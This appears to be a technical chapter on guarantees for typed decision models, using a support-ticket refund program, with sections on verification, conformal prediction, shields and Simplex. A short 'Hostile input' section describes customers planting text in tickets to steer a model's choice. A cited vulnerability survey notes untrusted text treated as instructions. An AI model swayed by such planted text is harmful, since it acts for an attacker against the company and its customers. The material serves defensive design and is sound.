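By design, a decision model guarantees only the type of its answer. A program that pays out money also needs the answer to be permitted in the current situation, to stay the same if the request is repeated, and to be correct. Suppose a support program uses the model to choose what to do about a ticket, and the options are refund, replace, explain and pass to staff. If the model returns "refund", the type guarantees only that the answer is one of those four options.

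| Property | How the answer could fail | What establishes the property |
|---|---|---|
| It has the declared type | The model returns "reimburse", which isn't on the list | The design of the model |
| It is permitted | The payment is 40 days old and the limit is 30 | The surrounding code |
| It is repeatable | The same request gets "replace" a minute later | Measurement, unless the serving software ensures it or the code stores the first answer |
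| It is correct | The customer only wanted an explanation | Measurement on tickets with known answers |

The output always has the declared type because the model computes one number for each declared option and cannot output anything else. *Narrow Decision Models* proves from the design of a network that the order of the options has no effect. Neither guarantee covers whether an answer is permitted or correct.

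Even the type guarantee applies only when an answer arrives. A connection can fail, and *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions can refuse a question and return no probabilities. The program needs a branch to handle a missing answer.

### The claim that Jev can't hallucinate

In the launch post, Almeida wrote that Jev can't hallucinate, and gave two reasons. The first is that a language model returns strings, which can contain anything, while Jev returns only values the programmer defined in advance. Almeida calls a type error mathematically impossible and says a single counterexample would refute that claim. The second is that every answer comes with a calibrated probability, so software can detect uncertain answers.

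Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, accepts the first point but argues that "no hallucinations" is close to true by definition when a model can output only fixed labels, and isn't evidence that anyone has solved the problem. Karo and ToxSec (2026), in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, object that Jev can be confidently wrong, so a program shouldn't treat Jev's judgment as permission to act.

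The two sides mean different things by "hallucination". Almeida uses it to mean invented content, such as an order number that doesn't exist or a team the company doesn't have. Jev can't produce these when the options are real. Neither can a language model under constrained decoding, if the schema lists the valid values.

The critics use the word for any confident answer that is false or has no support in the input, and Jev does produce such answers. In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's exam, it gave medical answers about a nonexistent organ, all of them of the right type.

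The probabilities don't close this gap. Even if Jev were perfectly calibrated, one in twenty of its answers at 0.95 would be wrong, and nothing in the output would show which ones. Its calibration is also imperfect, as its confident mistakes in the tests by Imperatrice and colleagues showed. So the claim holds for invented values but not for wrong answers, and it offers no protection to a company worried about refunding the wrong people.

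### Enumerating every combination of answers

More usefully, the closed list of answers lets a programmer check the surrounding code against every answer the model could give. The support ticket that Jevals recorded had four questions, with 4, 2, 4 and 2 possible answers, which makes 64 combinations. A computer can try them all in well under a second.

Suppose the company wants to be sure that its program never pays more than 50 dollars on one ticket without staff approval. The function below returns the amount to pay automatically. The value `duplicate`, which comes from the payment records, is the amount of a second, recent payment that the company hasn't refunded yet, or 0 if there is none. The company also adds a credit of 10 dollars for angry customers.

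```python
def automatic_refund(team, reply_today, frustration, wants_refund, duplicate):
    if wants_refund == "no" or team != "billing" or duplicate == 0:
        return 0
    amount = duplicate
    if amount > 50:
        return 0                  # hold for staff
    if frustration == "Angry":
        amount = amount + 10      # goodwill credit
    return amount
```

With a duplicate payment of 45 dollars, 62 of the 64 combinations are fine. In the other two, the team is billing, the customer wants a refund and the level is "Angry". The code wrongly pays 55 dollars in those cases because it checks the limit before it adds the credit. Ordinary testing could easily miss this mistake. A tester who tried ten different combinations at random would have a 71% chance of picking neither of the bad ones.

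The repair is to move the limit check below the credit. A proof by cases then covers all 64 combinations, and it holds for any confirmed duplicate payment of $d$ dollars:

| Case | Combinations | Automatic payment |
|---|---|---|
| The answer on refunds is "no" | 32 | 0 |
| "Yes" on refunds, but the team isn't billing | 24 | 0 |
| "Yes" on refunds, billing, any level except "Angry" | 6 | $d$ if $d \le 50$, otherwise 0 |
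| "Yes" on refunds, billing, "Angry" | 2 | $d + 10$ if $d + 10 \le 50$, otherwise 0 |

No row allows a payment above 50 dollars. This argument depends only on the list of possible answers, so it would hold for a badly trained model or one that picked answers at random. Proofs about the network itself are much harder.

The model returns probabilities, and there are far more than 64 possible sets of them. However, this function uses only the most probable team, the most probable level and whether each yes/no probability reaches its threshold, so the 64 combinations still cover every case. If the credit were instead 5 dollars times the expected frustration level, the programmer would have to reason about a range of credits from 0 to 15 dollars, because the expected level lies between 0 and 3.

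The list should also include "no answer" as an option for each question, which gives 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 225 combinations and reveals another fault. The function stops when `wants_refund` is "no" but continues when the value is missing. In the 15 combinations where that answer is missing and the team is billing, it pays a refund that stays within the limit but breaks the rule "no refund without a yes". Making the function stop on anything other than "yes" would fix this.

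*Secure Formal Raising* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a larger system, a policy checker that decides whether an AI system may carry out an operation, based on facts such as who requested it and whether a permit exists. The researchers tried all 1,536 combinations of seven such inputs and compared the results with a separately written rule. The checker admitted 24 of the 384 tool calls.

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) explains why it's worth trying every case. The paper tests whether hand-written clauses meant to cover only forbidden requests also cover some that the access policy grants. If a clause had 400 such counterexamples among 600,000 possible requests, a random test of 1,000 requests would miss all of them about half the time. Checking all 55 clauses exhaustively took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop.

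Twenty yes/no questions have just over a million combinations of answers, which are easy to check. Ten Choices with 255 options each have about $10^{24}$, too many to check one by one, so the programmer has to group the cases, as the table above does, or use a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample without trying each case separately.

Constrained decoding offers the same benefit, because a language model restricted to the same four fields can give only the same 64 replies. The benefit disappears when the program sends free text to the customer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies on unrestricted text, no algorithm can separate permitted outputs from forbidden ones in every case. For those policies, a filter that blocks all forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted texts. The result does not apply to checks on systems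 with finitely many states.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not show that the rule it checks is the right one. If the manager meant 50 dollars per customer and the programmer understood 50 dollars per ticket, the proof succeeds and the program is still wrong. *Secure Formal Raising* warns that its own separately written rule could contain the same misunderstanding as the checker.

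The guarantee also covers only one run of the function. If a customer sends two tickets about the same payment and the program handles them at the same moment, both runs may find that the payment hasn't been refunded. Each run then refunds 45 dollars, which is within the limit, and the customer is refunded twice. To prevent this, the program has to lock the payment record, whichever model it uses.

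Typed outputs don't guarantee that every customer who deserves a refund gets one. Suppose a calm customer paid 45 dollars twice and asked for one payment back. The customer gets nothing in 56 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, because the refund answer is "no" or the team isn't billing. In two more, the software holds the refund for staff because the level is "Angry". Enumeration can't show how often the model would return one of these 58 combinations for such a customer, which depends on how well the model reads real tickets.

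To guarantee that every deserving customer is paid regardless of the model's answers, the code would have to ignore those answers and refund every duplicate payment. The company would then not need the model. The proof about the limit would hold even for a function that always returned 0. Guarantees that hold for every possible answer can restrict what a program does, but they can't show that it uses the answers well.

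We can prove a weaker statement, that if the answers are correct and the confirmed duplicate is at most 40 dollars, the customer gets the money. If the duplicate is between 40 and 50 dollars, the repaired function pays a calm customer at once but makes an angry one wait for staff, because the angry customer's credit pushes the total over the limit. Nobody would have intended that, and a programmer who checks the combinations one by one has a good chance of noticing it.

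### Removing illegal options before asking

The refund function checks the limit after the model has answered. A program can also prevent some bad answers by leaving them off the list of allowed answers. In *The control layer for AI*, Louf distinguishes a model that "will not" do something from one that "cannot". Louf's company, .txt, sells constrained-decoding software, so this is a vendor's view, but the distinction is sound. A well-formed reply can still describe a discount that the company doesn't allow. To enforce a 500-dollar refund limit, Louf would build it into the decoder so that the model can only write amounts from 0 to 500.

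With a decision model, the code builds a new list of options for each request. For a payment that is 40 days old, it drops "refund" and offers "replace", "explain" and "pass to staff". Game-playing programs do the same when they list only the legal moves. Filtering the options first has an advantage over checking the answer later, because a check can only reject "refund", and the code then needs another way to decide what to do.

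Removing an option can change the relative probabilities a model assigns to the others. Suppose a model given the full list assigns 0.60 to refund, 0.30 to replace and 0.10 to explain. Dropping refund and rescaling gives 0.75 for replace and 0.25 for explain, but a new request without refund may return different probabilities. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that every option added to a Choice changed Jev's odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by more than the normal variation between runs. Munot took lists with several correct options and removed the most probable of these. The average probability of the next correct option then differed from the rescaled value by 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the model and dataset. A threshold tuned on the full list may therefore be wrong for the shortened one.

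Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoids the problem, because Jev evaluates questions in isolation. But this approach lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points in the same study.

In the extreme case, the list has only one option left. That option gets 1.00 whatever the ticket contains, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The 1.00 is therefore not evidence about the customer, and code that treats it as certainty is wrong to do so.

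### When the right answer isn't on the list

The option that describes what the customer wants can be missing from the list, either because a filter removed it or because the programmer didn't foresee that kind of request. Munot tested models on lists that contained no correct option, including 995 requests for which none of the offered software tools was suitable. Jev and d1, a decision model from Liquid AI, chose an option from every list. The average probability they gave their top choice was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the kind of list. Where the average was near 0.87, many of these choices would pass a threshold of 0.8.

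Adding "none of the above" helps, but Jev often failed to choose it in the TypedBench experiments.

The problem is smaller if the program asks about facts and actions separately. "What does the customer want?" is about a fact, so "refund" should stay on that list even if the payment is too old. The customer may still want a refund, and the code can then send an explanation of the 30-day rule. "What should the program do next?" is about an action, so it makes sense to remove forbidden options, as long as a safe one, such as passing the ticket to staff, always remains.

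A list can also contain more than one right answer. Munot asked three decision models which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, and had them choose every passage that supports the answer. Answering the question requires both birth dates. Jev gave 0.93 to the passage about Rubin and 0.07 to the one about Sharapova, and the other two models did much the same.

Relevance can't fully explain such gaps. Munot offered the models five identical copies of a correct option, so each copy should have received a probability of 0.20. The most and least probable copies differed by 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and by 37 to 79 for the other two models, which mostly chose whichever copy came first. A low probability in a Choice therefore doesn't mean that an option is wrong.

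### Repeating a request

Ordinary code usually gives the same output for the same input. Jev's choices nearly always repeat, but its exact probabilities usually don't.

| Test | Same decision | Identical probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 repeated comparisons, Denney and DiGiuseppe | 98.0% | 40.7% |
| 50 requests sent twice to Jev 1.14, *To Jev or Not to Jev* | 100% | 36% |
| 96 repeated requests, *JEV-as-a-Judge* | 100% | not reported |

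In Denney and DiGiuseppe's test, each option's probability moved by 0.012 on average between runs. A change this small rarely affects which option comes first, but it matters near a threshold. If a ticket gets 0.90 on one run and 0.89 on the next, the refund program goes ahead the first time and passes the ticket to a person the second time.

Batching is a common cause of such variation. A server runs requests from several customers through the network together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Since computers round after each addition, the order affects the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.0004 to 1.000 gives 1.000, and adding 0.0004 again still gives 1.000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0008, and the total rounds to 1.001.

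Serving software can avoid this by keeping the order fixed regardless of the other requests. Lane (2026) discusses one such system, DeepInfer, in *The Decoder Only Pours Part Of The Bedrock*. The variation isn't inherent to decision models. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Perplexity's pplx-decider 1.2 returned exactly the same probabilities for all 50 repeated requests.

If a program must treat the same ticket the same way every time, the simplest solution is to store the first answer and reuse it. The code then guarantees the same answer, but only for tickets that match exactly. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, rewording the instructions changed four of 48 decisions.

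A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a test in which Jev received each question eight times in identical form. It gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 37.5% to 39.3% of the questions, depending on the test set. When all eight answers agreed, they were right only 54% to 55% of the time. These questions were evidently hard for Jev, but the result shows that asking again and taking a majority vote is a poor way to catch errors.

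Answers can also change when a provider releases a new version of a model. TypeSafe AI replaced version 1.13.0 of Jev with 1.14.0 as its main release in October 2026. The September studies that *Typed Decision Models* reviews nearly all cover one version, so they can't show how much answers change between versions. Munot reports that Liquid AI and OpenAI publish no version number for the decision models in the study, so their customers may not know that a model has changed. A company that runs a downloaded model can keep the model's parameters fixed.

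The proof about the 50-dollar limit still holds after any such update because it does not depend on the model's answers. The 0.9 threshold might no longer be suitable, since the company chose it to fit the old version's probabilities.

### Hostile input

Some of the text in a state comes from people who want a particular answer, such as a customer who can try to influence the model through the wording of a ticket. Because the list of answers is closed, such text can't make a decision model write a new command or invent a fifth team, but it may affect which of the declared answers the model returns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites experiments in which hostile text manipulated Jev's decisions despite the fixed format. In another study, planted text shifted Jev's probabilities but had limited success in producing the answer the attacker wanted.

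How much harm planted text can do depends on the worst answer on the list. In the refund program, the proof by cases covers combinations chosen by an attacker as well as honest ones, so planted text can at most get a 50-dollar refund for someone who really did pay twice. If the options are "run this command" and "block it", planted text can do harm by getting the model to choose the first.

Most of the security problems that people have found in practice lie in the code around the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, collected 1,359 vulnerabilities in 523 public applications that use decision models, from the release of Jev until 26 November 2026. They sorted them by the security function that each one affects:

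| What the vulnerability affects | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of data and control of access | 604 | 44.4% |
| Making decisions and enforcing them | 538 | 39.6% |
| Limits on execution and resources | 212 | 15.6% |
| Security logs | 5 | 0.4% |

The most common type of weakness, with 202 cases, was sending sensitive data where it shouldn't go, for example to the company that hosts the model. Another 172 cases involved incomplete enforcement of the application's own rules. Only 35 were mainly about untrusted text that the program treated as instructions or evidence. These figures count reported weaknesses, mostly from the projects' public issue trackers. They don't measure how often an attack works, and planted text may be under-reported because it leaves no visible bug in the code.

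In one case, which involved no attacker, a home-automation program queried the model for the action that matched a request to lock the front door. The model returned "turn off", which was correct because the description of that option included locking. The program then translated "turn off" into unlocking and opened the door. A correct answer of the declared type had still produced the opposite of what the user wanted. Checking every option against a written list of intended effects would have exposed the error.

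In 77 cases the program continued unsafely when the model returned an error or no answer. The 225 combinations revealed the same fault in the refund function. One application approved deleting a file after the model's provider had rejected the request for a judgment.

Developers had begun to fix 1,089 of the vulnerabilities. The repair blocked the reported problem in 755 cases and worked only if the application was configured properly in another 136. The remaining 198 and the 270 that nobody had started to fix make up 34% of the total. Some developers left a gap open on purpose, because a stricter check would have blocked legitimate work or stopped automatic processes whenever the model was unavailable.

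Li and colleagues conclude that a model's judgment is not authorization, however confident the model is. A model may be right that an operation is harmless even though the person requesting it has no permission to perform it. They call for tests that feed deliberately wrong answers into the surrounding code, and for proofs that the essential security rules hold regardless of the model's behavior. A single programmer could do both for a program with 64 combinations of answers.

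## Checking the learned part, before and during use

Trying all 64 combinations of answers checked the refund code, but not how the network arrives at its answers. For some small networks, software can prove that the output stays within limits for a range of inputs. Most decision models are too large for such proofs to be practical, so the alternatives are statistical guarantees and code that limits the damage from wrong answers during use.

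### Bounding a network's output

Formal verification of a neural network $f$ starts with a region of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$. An ordinary program, the verifier, searches for a proof of

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

or for a counterexample, an input in the region with an unacceptable output. The region usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one. The verifier therefore calculates the range of values that each layer can produce from the range of the layer before it.

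Take a tiny network that estimates how far apart two payments are. Its inputs are the amounts $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 100 dollars. It has two hidden neurons, and the output is their sum:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ b-a), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Neural networks commonly use the function $\max(0, z)$, known as a ReLU. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 150.

With interval bounds, $a-b$ lies between −100 and 100, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 100. The same is true of $h_2$, so $y$ lies between 0 and 200. These bounds neither prove nor refute the property. An output of 200 would require $a-b$ and $b-a$ to both be 100, which is impossible, but the interval calculation doesn't account for the connection between the two neurons.

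Splitting the region solves the problem. If $a \ge b$, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y = a - b$. If $a < b$, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y = b - a$. In both cases $y$ is at most 100, so the property holds everywhere. If the limit had been 80, the search would have found a counterexample, such as $a = 100$ and $b = 0$.

Each neuron that can fall on either side of zero may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons allow up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Tighter bounds avoid most of this case splitting. For any $z$ between −100 and 100, $\max(0, z)$ is at most $50 + z/2$. This gives $h_1 \le 50 + (a-b)/2$ and $h_2 \le 50 + (b-a)/2$. When we add the two bounds, $a$ and $b$ cancel, which proves $y \le 100$ without splitting. The best verifiers combine linear bounds like these with splitting.

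### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method for solving linear inequalities to networks with ReLUs. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

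One property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The original checks of the ten properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is a case where the network breaks the property, which doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

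The competition's main track had 3,373 such problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. The table shows its results on six groups of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advisory for given positions and speeds | 186 | 100% |
| Learned parts of databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error, or a larger output for a larger input | 194 | 100% |
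| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box of sentence vectors | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, a photo classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small changes to pixels | 200 | 61.5% |

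The number of parameters isn't the only obstacle. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGGNet16 problems. But some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, while the organisers of the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. The percentages therefore don't measure how hard each kind of network is to check in general.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, far more than any other tool. But it gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the transformer set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a mistaken proof. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce proofs that separate software can check.

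The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a competitive verifier no longer has to take years to write.

### Regions of numbers and regions of text

The ACAS Xu properties work because the state is numeric. An engineer can describe "straight ahead and closing" as a range for each of five inputs, and every combination of values within those ranges is a possible situation. This is also true of the learned parts of databases in the competition, which resemble the caches and thread counts that SmartChoices controls.

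Nobody can exactly describe the region that contains all refund requests. The description would have to include "You took my payment twice in March", exclude "thanks for last week's refund", and correctly classify every other message anyone might send. With such a description, the company could sort its tickets without a network.

Researchers instead verify small regions around particular sentences. The sentence classifiers in the competition come from safeNLP, a benchmark with two sets of sentences, one about whether the user is talking to a robot and one about medical queries. Its creators reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all of a sentence's versions, and the classifier has to put every point in that box in the same class.

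The verifiers proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a point in a 30-dimensional space and may not correspond to any sentence. Even with a proof, a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof covers only the small classifier, not the much larger language model that produced the numbers.

Another approach allows each word's vector to move up to $\epsilon$ from its original position. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use this approach to check whether a model's classification of a sentence as positive or negative stays the same. A successful proof shows that the model gives the same answer throughout the allowed range, whether or not that answer is correct.

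### Transformers and closed weights

Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies uncertain numbers together. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, the linear expression $q - k + 1$ is a valid upper bound on their product. But at $q = 1$ and $k = -1$ it gives 3, although the product is −1. The bound $-q + k + 1$ gives exactly −1 at that point but is too loose elsewhere. Liu and colleagues combine the two bounds with a ReLU, so that existing methods for ReLUs can tighten the result. They tested this on small transformers, including TinyBERT, and describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the bounds, and its advantage over earlier methods grows with the depth of the network.

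Decision models are much larger than the networks in most of this work. NDM-Block has a body of 110 million parameters. The models in the open Decision 2.0 family range from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, according to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026). The number of inputs also matters. A 500-token ticket, with 768 numbers per token, has 384,000 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a region of inputs through all of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, about as large as NDM-Block's body. The region extends only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest replacement of one token by another, so it contains no other sentence, and the result doesn't cover a customer who words the same request differently. The method also estimates part of the error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by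 a safety factor, so the result for the whole network is strong evidence rather than a strict proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a more realistic region that contains each word's synonyms. They study language models with up to 2 billion parameters, but verify one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. A better verifier couldn't prove the model stable in those cases, because the synonym does change the prediction. A choice among four teams would probably change less often than a choice among all possible tokens.

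None of this work verifies a decision model on a region that covers the ways customers might phrase a request. Outsiders couldn't verify Jev, because a verifier needs the network's parameters to calculate its bounds and TypeSafe AI hasn't published them. The company could run a verifier itself, but a proof about version 1.13.0 wouldn't carry over to 1.14.0. Memory is a limit even with open parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools have to keep all the matrices on one processor, and they adapt methods for spreading the work over several.

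Customers of a closed model can still test a finite list of variants. If six words in a ticket each have two synonyms, there are $3^6 = 729$ versions. Sending them all to Jev, at 700 tokens each, would cost about 2 cents. The test covers every version on the list, though Jev's probabilities vary slightly between runs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 80% of the time. It needs only the model's outputs. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

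Suppose staff have labelled nine tickets with the right team. The model gave the right team these probabilities, from highest to lowest:

| Ticket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right team | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

With $n$ labelled tickets and a target rate of $1 - \alpha$, the cutoff is the probability in position

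$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is 0.35. For each new ticket, the program keeps every team with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives 0.52 to technical, 0.41 to billing and 0.07 to sales, the set is {technical, billing}. If it gives 0.97 to billing, the set contains only billing. If it gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the set is empty, and a person should look at the ticket.

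The guarantee depends on where the new ticket's right team would rank if added to the same table. If the new ticket comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its right team's probability is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of landing in the top eight, in which case the set contains the right team. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets are larger than a good model's.

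The 80% is an average over many possible calibration sets. The true rate for any one cutoff typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points with nine tickets, and by about 1.3 points with 999.

The argument also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new tickets could have arrived in any order with equal probability. This assumption fails when the mix of tickets changes. If the model is worse at Portuguese tickets than at English ones and the company expands in Brazil, the sets will contain the right team less often than promised, and the company won't be able to tell from the sets alone. It has to label new tickets and recalculate the cutoff.

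*Decision-Centric Research* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a decision model for scientific work, with the aim of producing sets of answers that contain the right one 95% of the time. The researchers set the cutoff on some domains and tested it on another, so the theoretical guarantee did not apply and they had to measure the rate. The sets were smaller when the model had more useful information. When it could use the state as well as the question, its sets were 57.4% smaller on average than those of a version that used only the question, and they contained the right answer at a similar rate.

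A prediction set that contains every possible answer is always right but useless. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports that its sets contained the correct answer at close to the target rate of 90%, but 72.7% of them contained both "yes" and "no". Those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other 27.3%. If the overall rate was exactly 90%, about 37% of the single answers were wrong (10 divided by 27.3). A program that acts whenever the set contains one answer therefore can't assume that answer is right 90% of the time.

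For a yes/no question, a more useful guarantee covers one kind of mistake. Suppose the company has 99 tickets that staff have marked as not asking for a refund. It sets the threshold at the second-highest probability the model gave these tickets, and goes ahead only when a ticket's probability is above that threshold. A new ticket of the same kind has at most a 2% chance of exceeding it. The guarantee doesn't cover how many genuine requests get through, which depends on how well the model separates the two kinds of ticket.

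This is still just a threshold, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) points out in a study of passport photos. In that study, thresholds tuned in the ordinary way had error rates as low or lower, but without a guarantee for each class. The choice therefore depends on whether the company needs a stated limit on one kind of error or the best results on its own data.

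### Shields

The other option is to let the model make mistakes and stop the harmful ones during use. A shield is conventional code that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before it takes effect. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the method in reinforcement learning to 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues. To build a shield, engineers write a safety rule and a model of how each action can change the world. Software then works out in advance which actions always leave a safe way to continue.

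Suppose a network controls the inlet valve of a tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 20 litres a minute, and after the order to close, water keeps flowing for one more minute. The tank must never overflow. A check of the next minute alone would allow the valve to be open at 80 litres. But the tank would then be full when the order to close came, and another 20 litres would follow. The shield has to look further ahead:

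$$\text{level} + 20 + 20 \le 100$$

It therefore allows "open" only at 60 litres or below, and replaces it with "close" at any higher level.

This proves that a tank that starts in a safe state never overflows, whatever the network does. But the proof applies only to the engineers' model of the tank. If the real valve can add 25 litres a minute, a tank at 60 litres may reach 110. A faulty level sensor would also defeat the shield. And the rule covers only overflow, so a network could satisfy it by keeping the valve closed until the tank runs dry.

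The 50-dollar limit in the refund program is a simple shield that doesn't need to look ahead. It works because the amount is a number in the payment records. No shield could enforce "never refund a customer who didn't ask", because the program can only check what the customer asked for by using the model.

### The Simplex arrangement

Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that normally runs the system with a simple backup controller that engineers can analyse fully. A small piece of switching code monitors the system's state and hands control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. (Simplex is unrelated to the simplex method behind Reluplex.)

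Consider a warehouse cart that a neural network drives at 10 metres per second. The simple controller does nothing except brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The switching code checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, and the network can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the cart could travel 1.01 metres and reach a speed of 10.2. The distance it needs is then

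$$1.01 + \frac{10.2^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 11.4 \text{ metres}$$

If the obstacle is closer than that, the code has to switch to braking now.

This proves that the cart never hits a stationary obstacle, as long as the sensor detects the obstacle and the brakes work as specified. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, stopping from 10 metres per second takes 20 metres instead of 10, and the proof no longer applies. Nobody has to analyse the network, so it can be as large and opaque as its developers like.

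A shield replaces individual actions, while Simplex hands the whole task to a reserve controller. Programs that use learned decisions often have something like a reserve controller, such as SmartChoices' default option or the staff who take over uncertain tickets. But the refund program hands a ticket to staff only when the model's own probability is low, so a confident mistake doesn't trigger the switch. Simplex's trigger depends on measurements that the complex controller can't influence.

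### Waymo's validation layer

Self-driving cars are a large-scale example of combining a learned driver with separate checks. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo describes its large neural model, which combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. The model's parts exchange learned vectors, which people can't read directly. The model also produces structured outputs such as objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo says these outputs allow correctness and safety checks while the car is driving.

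In Waymo's system, the learned model proposes a trajectory, the path the car should follow, and a separate onboard validation layer checks it. This resembles a shield because the layer checks the model's output. A program can compare a planned path with the positions of known objects far more easily than it can interpret millions of internal numbers. Waymo doesn't explain in this account which rules the layer applies, what happens when it rejects a path, or whether anyone has proved anything about the layer.

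The structured outputs also come from a neural network. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, a check against its list of objects will approve a path through that person. The validation layer would need independent sensor data to catch such an error, and Waymo doesn't specify what data the layer uses.

Waymo reports well over 100 million fully autonomous miles and less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Those figures describe the whole system, including its training, simulation and sensors, so they don't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented.
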